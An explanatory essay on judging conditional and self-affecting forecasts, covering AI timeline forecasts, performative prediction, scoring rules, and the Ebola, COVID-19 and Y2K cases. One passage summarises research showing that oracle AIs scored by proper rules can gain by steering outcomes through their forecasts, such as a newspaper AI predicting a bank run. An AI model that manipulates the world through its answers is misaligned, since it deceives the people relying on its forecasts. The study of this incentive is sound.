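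The same survey included evidential questions. Respondents imagined that a repeat of the trial in 2026 had found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial doesn't cause outbreaks, so the increase can only show how respondents would react to the result. Parry and colleagues carefully describe the higher result as "associated with" a doubling of the risk.

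They could also compare people's forecasts before and after the real result. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their risk forecast, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of these people had just learned that they had badly overestimated the novices, yet more than half didn't lower their risk forecast. This may be reasonable, since skilled people or laboratory accidents could also cause an outbreak.

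### Worlds where the intervention really happens

Researchers can run a randomised trial on a simulated world, though nobody can run one of an AI treaty. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. An AI model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts later events, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. To test a forecast of what a change would cause, the researchers copy the saved game, make the change themselves and play the copy on.

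The experiment tested two changes, turning a civilisation's government into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models made each forecast with and without being told of the change. All nine were more accurate on average when told. Their average Brier scores, which measure squared error, fell by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A model might change its forecast merely because the question contains an "if". Lee and colleagues checked this on one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real condition, a change to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition and not just to the wording, but it was responding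 badly. This seems inconsistent with the improvements in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues describe their work on conditional questions as a demonstration.

Lee and colleagues have designed the test that would matter most here but haven't yet released the data for it. A civilisation that becomes a republic by itself may already be richer or more advanced than its neighbours, so republics could do well in ordinary games even if changing government doesn't help them. With enough ordinary games, the researchers could compare how republics usually fare with how civilisations fare when the change is imposed, and see whether forecasters confuse the two.

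## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts?

The AI models that forecast games of Freeciv couldn't change a game by forecasting it. People who publish dates for AGI might change when it arrives, because their readers include people who could speed it up or delay it. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 may pay for more chips, and a senator who expects the same may vote to limit them. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes that outcome less likely.

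### Merton's bank

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, other depositors see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank is ruined. The rumour was false when it started, but it came true because people believed it. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

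Merton was especially worried that whoever spread the rumour could cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right, which he calls a "reign of error". He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines the term more strictly: the belief must cause the outcome, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this, so Biggs wouldn't count their expectation as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

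By this definition, OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy, even if it makes the company work faster, because everyone understands that a goal is meant to influence the work. Investors who put money into AI because they think AGI is coming soon whether or not they invest would be closer to Merton's depositors.

### Can a published forecast be correct?

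In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how two papers challenged this view in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote one about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote the other about elections, in which a forecast can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a *private* prediction, which affects nobody, from a *public* one, which people can react to. They asked when a public prediction would still come true after people reacted to it.

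The answer takes four steps:

1. Call the published probability p, and the true probability after people have reacted to it R(p). The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. A value of p for which this holds is a *fixed point*.
2. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the true probability must be equal to that or higher, because no probability is below 0%.
3. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the true probability must be equal to that or lower.
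4. Now raise p gradually from 0% to 100%. The true probability starts at or above the published one and ends at or below it. If R has no sudden jumps, the two must be equal somewhere along the way.

A correct public forecast exists whenever people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of many numbers, such as a probability for every year.

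Suppose that publishing a probability p of some disaster makes people take precautions, so that the true risk becomes 0.5 − 0.4p. A correct forecast must satisfy p = 0.5 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5 / 1.4, or about 36%. If a forecaster calculates that the risk would be 50% without a published forecast, and then publishes that figure, the forecast will be wrong because the true risk will fall to 30%.

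Suppose instead that the government acts only if the stated risk reaches 30%, and that acting cuts the true risk from 50% to 5%.

| Published risk | True risk if precautions increase gradually | True risk if the government acts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 29% | 38% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 5% |
| 36% | 36% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

In the case shown in the last column, no forecast can be correct. Any forecast below 30% is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk stays at 50%. Any forecast of 30% or more is too high, because the government acts and the risk falls to 5%. The fixed-point argument fails here because R jumps at 30%. Jumps like this are common in politics, since a bill either passes or doesn't.

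The problem is less severe if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose every value between 25% and 35% is equally likely. A published forecast of 29.5% then has about a 45% chance of making the government act, and the overall risk is 0.45 × 5% + 0.55 × 50%, or about 29.5%. The forecast again matches what the forecaster believes, though the forecaster will soon learn whether the risk is really 5% or 50%.

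A correct forecast may also be hard to find, even if it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how much people will believe the forecast. In the first example, suppose people take only half the expected precautions, so that the true risk is 0.5 − 0.2p. If the forecaster publishes 36%, the true risk will be 43%. The correct forecast would have been about 42%.

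*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identified a more basic difficulty. In economies where people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result therefore answers Morgenstern's claim that correct public prediction is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that any particular forecaster can achieve it.

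### Two correct forecasts of the same event

Self-fulfilling forecasts can have the opposite problem, where more than one forecast is correct. Suppose that if experts put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 40%, investors hold back and the true chance is 20%. If experts say 40% or more, investors fund many more data centres and the true chance is 60%. Forecasts of 20% and 60% would then both be correct if published. Knowing more about chips or algorithms wouldn't help anyone choose between them, because the true chance depends on which one is published.

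When a forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts, its errors are hard to correct. If AGI will probably arrive in 2029 when experts say the chance is 60%, but probably won't when they say 20%, the experts will probably look perceptive whichever number they give.

Palacio-Vera uses two kinds of people to explain the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. *Hermits* do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they think it will be busy. *Trackers* do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group with many hermits, the main difficulty in making a correct public forecast is getting the private one right. If everyone in a group of trackers believes a forecaster, the forecaster can make a public forecast come true even if it had no basis.

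Some readers of an AI timeline do what they expect others to do, and some do the opposite. Companies that fear falling behind will spend more if they expect their rivals to, while a government may step in only because it expects nobody else to. The same forecast date could therefore speed AI up through the companies and slow it down through the government, and we can't tell from the theory which effect is larger.

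### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that when we predict disasters, we often underestimate how hard other people will work to prevent them. He calls this *sleepwalk bias*. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fears about computers failing in the year 2000.

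He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also mix up predictions and warnings. If we read a warning as a prediction, it will seem too pessimistic.

Forecasters may have a reason to leave unclear whether their forecast assumes that nobody acts. Everybody knows that people will take *some* action, so "disaster is likely, all things considered" is much more alarming than "disaster will follow if nobody does anything", and may do more to prevent the disaster. Schubert notes that people may make such predictions precisely because they are self-defeating. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay building on his, uses the same idea to explain why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. If they publicly allowed for the world's response, they might weaken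 the worry that was driving it.

A forecast doesn't always change the outcome it forecasts. The essay gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win, because he knows the forecast depends on his playing as usual. But a minister who reads that disaster is unlikely may not realise that the forecaster assumed the minister would act.

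Commenters on Schubert's essay replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, though its generals had wanted to avoid a war on two fronts. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but didn't fill them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders assumed that the authorities had the economy under control. Another commenter added climate change, which is happening despite the warnings.

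Schubert answered that he had never said sleepwalking doesn't happen, only that people expect it more often than it occurs. A case counts against him only if people wrongly expected someone to prevent the disaster, as the traders in 2008 seem to have done. But we can't tell from either side's list how common the bias is, because people remember striking cases. One commenter proposed checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but admitted that this would be hard.

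In an addition to the essay, Schubert lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The danger may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or not outweigh voters' more immediate concerns. Conflicts may stop people from cooperating, or the problem may be technically harder than people thought. AI meets several of these conditions. Companies and countries are competing, progress may be very fast, and people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Schubert gives AGI as a possible example of a hard-to-observe danger. So the bias is a weaker reason for optimism about AI than about a slow and visible problem.

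Sleepwalk bias is also no reason to lower a forecast that already takes likely policies into account, because that would count them twice.

AI 2027 combined the two aims that Schubert wants to separate. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be accurate, but they also wrote on its front page that they hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". They deny in a footnote that they want a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if readers do steer toward a better future than the one forecast, the forecast will turn out less accurate.

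### Do conditional forecasts avoid the problem?

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts as the solution. In the example where no single figure is correct, the forecaster could say, "50% if the government does nothing, and 5% if it acts." Both numbers stay correct whatever the government decides, so the forecaster can give the warning without having to exaggerate to get a response.

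A commenter agreed that people should make more conditional forecasts, but objected to calling the original problem a paradox. For quantities that vary continuously, such as degrees of warming, the 1954 argument shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, meaning one that stays correct after people react to it. The commenter thought failures would be rare in practice, and gave the example of a friend determined to prove your prediction of their half-marathon time wrong. This seems too optimistic about governments, which often act at thresholds, though uncertainty about the threshold reduces the problem.

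Publishing a conditional forecast can change which condition comes true. A government that reads that the risk is 50% if it does nothing and 5% if it acts has a strong reason to act. It would have less reason if the second figure were 45%. The forecast is still correct, but anyone who wants the overall risk also needs to know how likely the government is to act after reading it. Publishing that probability can make it wrong, because ministers who learn that a safety law is 95% likely to pass may decide that they needn't work on it.

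A reaction can also change the conditional probability itself. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2028 if no government slows development. Investors read this and build more data centres, and the chance without a slowdown rises to 80%. The condition covers only what governments do. The forecaster could add conditions about investors and about researchers changing jobs, but the forecast would soon be too long to use. It makes more sense to state the most important conditions and then look for a fixed point for the rest.

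### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem since 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when people act on a model's predictions and so change the data it predicts. For example, a navigation service that predicts an empty road will send drivers there, which adds traffic. A video site that predicts you will like a video puts it at the top of the page, which makes you more likely to click on it.

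The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, publish its new predictions, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues studied when this process converges. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so that retraining wouldn't change it (a fixed point). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, in which nothing you hear challenges what you believe. A different model might still make smaller errors on the data that result from its own use.

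Retraining is sure to reach a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the formula for the model's errors curves as the model changes, and β measures how much that formula's slope shifts when the data change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the data must change by less than the model does.

In the example with gradual precautions, ε is 0.4. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps publishing the latest true risk will say 50%, 30%, 38%, 34.8% and then 36.1%, with the error shrinking by 60% each time. In the example with a government threshold, the same forecaster will alternate between 50% and 5% indefinitely. If readers reacted strongly enough, the forecasts of groups that update their AI timelines every quarter could also swing back and forth, even if each update was careful.

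In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a single public forecast for a whole market or election, while the machine learning models in Perdomo and colleagues' work make a separate prediction about each person. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's aim as finding methods to produce models that work well on the data those models bring about. The 1954 argument usually fits AI timelines better because it concerns a single public forecast.

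Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that performative prediction offers two ways to reduce errors. *Learning* means predicting the present world better, and *steering* means pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict.

### Why a forecaster might prefer to steer

A *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, grades forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by being honest. This guarantee usually depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) credits John McCarthy with spelling out this assumption in 1956.

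*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) drops the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is published. An honest forecast is therefore a fixed point. The paper proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

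The example with gradual precautions shows why. The honest forecast is about 36%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2296, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 39% lowers the true risk to 34% and gets an expected score of 0.2278. The forecast is five points too high, but the outcome is slightly easier to predict because the risk is further from 50%, and this lowers the expected score by more than the error raises it.

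The gain there is tiny, but with the threshold it is large. A forecaster who wants the best score will say exactly 30%, knowing that the government will then act and reduce the true risk to 5%. The expected score is 0.11, where lower is better, while any forecast below 30% scores about 0.29 or worse. The public might be grateful for this lie, since it prevents a disaster. But if the same forecaster does it a hundred times, only about five disasters will happen, and the government may stop listening.

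A forecaster gains by steering toward a more certain outcome, whether or not that outcome is good for anyone else. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% are equally good and 60% is worse, so the AI has no incentive from the score to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. A commenter on *proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that a similar incentive may explain why people are overconfident, since claiming better odds than you have can be useful if confidence helps you succeed.

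For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best forecast as close to honest as anyone wants, as long as there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rewards can become very uneven. A human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, as in "before 2030, between 2030 and 2040, or later?", no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best forecast is arbitrarily close to honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can encourage manipulation, and built a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

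Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes and scored forecasts by the Brier rule. The best-scoring forecasts missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. The researchers describe errors above 5–10% as common, but their simulated situations were simple, and forecasts could influence the outcomes much more than real forecasts usually do.

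A different remedy is to stop the forecaster from gaining by influencing the outcome. In repeated training, for example, the forecaster treats the current state of the world as given, predicts it as well as possible, and repeats this after people react. Prediction markets come close to this if each trader is too small to move the price. Oesterheld and colleagues had in mind *oracle AIs*, systems that would only answer questions and might therefore be safer than ones that act. An oracle trained to score best once its answers had taken effect would have an incentive to influence the world through those answers.

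Human timeline forecasters are seldom paid according to their Brier score, so they have little reason to report 39% instead of 36% to improve it. They are more likely to care about policy, money or reputation, which could give them much stronger incentives to adjust their forecasts.

### Have AI timeline forecasts changed anyone's decisions?

Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is whether the person would have acted differently if they had believed something else. It also works as a test of influence, and a forecast doesn't pass it just by being read. For AI 2027, we would need reason to think that a vice-president or an investor would have chosen differently if the forecast had given 2045 as its date.

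The best-known reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance. Axios reports that the vice-president read it, and Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2026, count him among its millions of readers. The Irish Examiner says more cautiously that he "appeared to reference" it in a May 2025 interview. When a pause in AI development came up, Vance didn't dismiss the idea but wondered whether China would pause too.

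Some people who discussed the interview thought it remarkable that a vice-president would consider a pause because AI might escape human control. Others thought the scenario had backfired by making a pause look like a way to lose to China. Neither side could show what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. American officials had for years seen new technology as a contest with China, so he might well have asked the same question anyway.

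Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo gave a later date, which suggests that he had taken 2027 seriously. Marcus went further and wrote that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". But Krishnan's anger isn't evidence that anyone based a decision on the 2027 date. To support Marcus's claim, we would need to find a particular policy or investment that its makers would have rejected if they had expected AGI later.

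In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies could succeed in automating the whole of AI research "any year now", and gave about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. The hearing shows that senators had access to the forecast, but not whether it changed any of their minds. They may have invited him because they were already worried.

Company leaders have used short timelines to argue for policies. Amodei's January 2025 forecast appeared in an essay calling for strict limits on chip sales to China. He used the short date as a reason to keep America ahead by slowing a rival, not as a reason for a general slowdown. But his use of the forecast as an argument doesn't mean it changed Anthropic's position, because the company might have wanted the same limits if he had expected powerful AI in 2035.

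The claim that forecasts *created* the race is mostly conjecture. A speaker on Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* says that AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that also expected AGI around 2027, "hyperstition" the race, or help make it real by describing it. *se gyges response to ai 2027* says that readers like Vance, who don't follow AI closely, will take the scenario to be about OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that its assumptions suit the companies' pitches to investors. Both suggestions are plausible, since a story about two rivals nearing superintelligence could frighten each into spending more. But OpenAI and Anthropic were competing before either work came out, and they have obvious commercial reasons to continue.

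Forecasts could also encourage a slowdown. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause in the same publication that moved its forecast earlier. But AI 2040, which it published in July, had already recommended a long delay, so the new forecast may have made the group more urgent but didn't give it the idea. Amodei called for slower progress before the November forecast, so that forecast can't have caused his call, though earlier ones might have.

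The clearest case of a timeline affecting someone's plans is a private one. In 2024, Kokotajlo expected to need his money soon and gave his timeline forecast as the reason. He would not have had that reason if his median had been 2060. Nobody has published a statement in which Vance, Krishnan or a senator gives a timeline as the reason for a policy.

Researchers could test more directly how timelines influence decisions. Biggs describes experiments that randomly give people different beliefs and compare what they do. For instance, congressional staff could read the same briefing on AI with a median forecast of either 2029 or 2045, chosen at random, and then say how they would divide a budget between faster development and safety. The experiment would measure only their stated choices, and it might understate the effect of a forecast that everyone around them was discussing.

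Some newspapers exaggerated the AI Futures Project's move to later dates in January 2026. The exaggeration didn't come from any news about AI, so it created something like a natural experiment. If forecasts drive investment or legislation, people who read those articles should have felt a little less urgency than people who read the group's own figures. The difference would be hard to measure, because the group moved its dates earlier again in April.

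## If a predicted harm does not occur, did the safety measure work?

Suppose experts warn of an AI disaster, a government slows AI down, and the disaster doesn't come. People who supported the slowdown will say it worked, and opponents will say there was never anything to fear. The quiet outcome has at least four possible explanations:

- *The measure worked.* The danger was real, and the harm would have happened without the measure.
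- *The danger was never real*, or it was much smaller than people feared.
- *The harm is late.* It is still coming.
- *Luck.* The danger was real and the measure made no difference, but the harm happened not to occur.

Several of these can be partly true at once. A measure might prevent half the harm from a danger that experts had overestimated tenfold.

People who read a conditional warning as a flat prediction usually conclude that the danger was never real. They hear "thousands will die unless we act" as "thousands will die", so when everyone acts and few people die, the expert looks foolish. Good preparation makes a danger look as if it never needed any, which is sometimes called the *preparedness paradox*.

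The opposite mistake is to credit the safety measure whenever the predicted harm does not occur. If the harm does occur, people who reason this way can say the measure was too weak, so no outcome counts against the warning. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, noted that this reasoning left officials who spent heavily on fixing computers before the year 2000 with little risk of blame, because they could always credit an uneventful New Year to the spending.

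### How far should a quiet outcome change our minds?

Suppose we start out undecided, with a 50% chance that a danger is real and a 50% chance that it is a false alarm. If it is real, the harm is 80% likely without a safety measure and 20% likely with one. If it is a false alarm, there is a 5% chance of harm either way. Now picture 1,000 equally likely futures in which the government takes the measure, and assume that the measure never causes the harm itself:

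| | Harm occurs | No harm, thanks to the measure | No harm, and there would have been none anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger (500 futures) | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| False alarm (500 futures) | 25 | 0 | 475 |

No harm occurs in 875 of these futures, and the danger is real in 400 of those 875. If no harm occurs, we should therefore lower our probability that the danger was real from 50% to 46%. The table also gives the probability of each explanation for the absence of harm: 34% that the measure worked, 11% that we were lucky and 54% that it was a false alarm.

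If nobody takes the measure, the harm occurs in 400 of the 500 futures with a real danger. That leaves 100 quiet futures in which the danger is real and 475 in which it isn't, so belief in the danger should fall to 17%. In symbols:

P(real | no harm) = P(no harm | real) × P(real) / P(no harm)

With the measure: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.46

Without it: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.17

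Someone who forgets that the warning was conditional will lower their belief in the danger to 17%, when it should fall only to 46%. It is also a mistake to treat the absence of harm as proof of the danger. In this example, harm despite the measure would have raised belief to 80%, so the absence of harm has to lower it at least a little.

Repeated harmless outcomes can refute the warning, but only slowly. It would take about nine with the measure in place to lower belief in the warning as much as one without it. The more effective the measure, the less we learn from each harmless outcome. If the measure cut the chance of harm from a real danger to 5%, the same as for a false alarm, a harmless outcome would leave our belief in the warning at 50%, where it started.

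We also learn less from the absence of harm if the harm could still come later. Suppose only half of any coming harm would have shown up by now. If none has occurred without the measure, belief in the prediction then falls to 38%, not 17%. We learn even less when the harm is rare. The biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% without two safeguards and 0.4% with them. Both estimates could be right or both wrong, and a 2028 without a major epidemic would hardly help us tell which.

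We need evidence besides the outcome to tell whether the measure worked. We can look at places that didn't adopt it, check whether the harm was already falling before it began, and test parts of the forecast that didn't depend on it. People have tried all three methods on older warnings.

### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014 Ebola was spreading fast in Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), a study from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), projected about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, if there were no additional interventions and no changes in how communities behaved, such as safer burials. The study added that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" once the planned measures were in place. International Business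 Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) had the headline "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January, CDC Says", which omitted the condition, though the article's first sentence included it.

The day after the target date, USAID (2015), the American aid agency, listed 18,818 cases in the two countries. The projection for reported cases was therefore about 29 times the real number. (Comparing 18,818 with 1.4 million gives 74 times, but that sets reported cases against an estimate that includes unreported ones.)

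Since aid did arrive and people did change their behaviour, the outcome doesn't refute the projection. But earlier dates give some idea of how good it was:

| Date | Place | Projected without further measures | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2014 | Liberia | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| 13 September 2014 | Sierra Leone | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| 31 October 2014 | Liberia | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| 20–21 January 2015 | Both | about 550,000 | 18,818 |

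The September figures are a fair test of the model because little had changed by then, and it was within 9% both times. But they test it only about two weeks ahead. The January figure depended on the same growth continuing for almost five months, long enough for small errors in the growth rate to become large errors in the number of cases. If 8,000 cases at the end of September double every 20 days, there are about 390,000 by 20 January. If they double every 30 days, there are about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

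Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that isolating and caring for patients prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. That is a little over half of the gap between the 23,000 cases projected and the 6,525 reported. The rest must have other causes, such as changes in behaviour or a projection that was too high.

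Even the 9,100 figure isn't independent evidence, because it came from the same model. The modelers adjusted the share of patients in each kind of care, and the risk of infection in each, until the model matched the real case counts. Then they reran the model with the isolated patients at home instead. This is a reasonable way to estimate the size of an effect if the model is right, but it can't show that it is.

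There is good evidence that the model's growth assumption was wrong. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) found that local outbreaks had mostly grown more slowly than exponentially from the start. This was true even before any large intervention in Guéckédou, the district of Guinea where the epidemic probably began. Ebola spreads mainly within families and at funerals, so there are soon fewer new people for it to infect, and people become more careful when their neighbours fall ill.

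When a forecast gives figures both with and without more help, the figure with help can be checked against what happened. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* reports that one team's model predicted 170,000 Ebola cases in a single Liberian county at worst, and 40,000 even with much more effort to contain the disease. The whole country had 10,678, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016). The extra effort can't explain why the lower forecast was several times too high, because that forecast already included it.

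Timing can rule out a particular measure as the reason a harm did not occur. The American military built 11 treatment units in Liberia, which treated a total of 28 patients, according to Stars and Stripes (2015), relaying the New York Times. Cases had fallen drastically before the first of these units opened, so they can't have caused the fall, though other units that opened earlier might have. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the American aid agency's response, still defended building them, arguing that nobody knows where a fire will break out, but a fire station needs to be there when it does. A precaution can be sensible given what people knew when they took it, even if it had no effect.

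It is harder to separate the effects of official measures from the effects of what people did for themselves. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus* simulated Liberia's Lofa County with the treatment beds it actually got but no change in behaviour. Half of the simulations gave at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, about twice the real total for the whole of Liberia. The model fit the data when a gradual change in behaviour was added. But health workers were teaching people about Ebola at the time, so some of that change was a result of the official response.

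Ebola killed more than 11,000 people, so the danger was clearly real. Isolation and changed behaviour almost certainly reduced it, and the projection was probably also far too high. Both can be true, and nobody has convincingly shown how much of the gap between the projection and the outcome each explains. The CDC's own account, *Ebola in West Africa*, credits the worst-case figures with helping to bring about the international response, so the projection may also have been partly self-defeating.

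### COVID-19 in Great Britain

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). They expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour, a condition they called "unlikely". The government closed down social life that same day, and BusinessLIVE (2020) reported that the research had helped to persuade it. The condition therefore never held.

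The forecast combined two main figures, that 81% of people would catch the virus and that 0.9% of those infected would die. The second can still be tested, because deaths per infection don't depend much on lockdowns as long as hospitals can cope. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that about one person in eight in England had antibodies in December 2020, before vaccines could have made much difference. By the end of that month, the official count of COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom was above 70,000. At that rate, 81% infected would mean about 450,000 deaths. This estimate is rough, but it makes it very hard to argue that the danger was never real.

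The 81%, however, assumes that people carry on as normal while their neighbours die, so 510,000 is the wrong baseline for judging the lockdown. Subtracting the real deaths from 510,000 gives the combined effect of the law, official advice, vaccines and ordinary caution. To find the effect of the law alone, we would need to know what people would have done without it.

Sweden gives some idea of what happens without a lockdown, because it relied much more on advice. The 510,000 deaths projected for Great Britain would be about 80,000 in a country of Sweden's size, and Sweden had about 10,000 by the end of 2020. So a country could avoid most of the projected deaths without a British-style lockdown. But Swedes also stayed at home more, and their government banned large gatherings, so Sweden doesn't show what happens if nobody acts. Norway, with half as many people and stricter early rules, had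 fewer than 500 deaths that year. Comparing Sweden with Britain might suggest that the lockdown was unnecessary, but with so few countries the choice of comparison matters a lot, and comparing Sweden with Norway might suggest the opposite.

Timing doesn't settle the question either. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from death records and argued that fatal infections were probably already falling in Britain before the legal lockdown began on 23 March. If he is right, the lockdown didn't start the decline. But the government had by then been telling people to avoid each other for a week, and that advice could have caused it, so his argument doesn't support the view that no measure was needed.

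Ferguson and colleagues also estimated that a milder policy of isolating the sick and protecting the old might halve the deaths. Imperial College London (2020) put the resulting toll at about 250,000. By the middle of 2022, more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates. The similarity between the two numbers is mostly a coincidence, because the forecast did not account for Britain's repeated lockdowns or the vaccines that followed.

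### The year 2000 bug

In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Some people expected power cuts and a recession. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and then almost nothing happened. The committee concluded that the spending was necessary.

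In this case, unlike the other two, many places did much less. The committee reports that most analysts thought Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States. Those countries also had few problems, which the committee found "somewhat surprising". Quiggin adds Eastern Europe and millions of small businesses as further examples, and concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks nearly everyone should have waited for systems to fail and then fixed them.

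The comparison is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

First, people disagree about how little the other countries did. A widely quoted figure put the Italian government's spending at only £1.6 million. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, found that this covered only the running cost of Italy's coordination office, not the billions that departments and companies had spent. But Russia did spend far less than Britain.

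Second, the places that waited learned from those that acted earlier. They could use American software to find faults, and multinational companies fixed their own local offices. Quiggin replies that if copying was so cheap, Australia should have copied too. This is a good argument about Australia, but it can't apply to every country, because some country had to do the work first.

Third, countries hid their problems. The committee lists 32 that reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, though reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Others set their clocks back or ran systems by hand for a while. Still, nobody could have hidden a collapsed power grid, so this can't explain the absence of disasters.

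The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) suggests that companies that did nothing escaped disruption by luck. One company might well have been lucky, but luck is a poor explanation for a whole group. If 20 unprepared countries each had a 20% chance of serious disruption, the chance that all would escape is about 1%. It would be higher if their risks were linked, so that they escaped or failed together, but then we would need to know what linked them.

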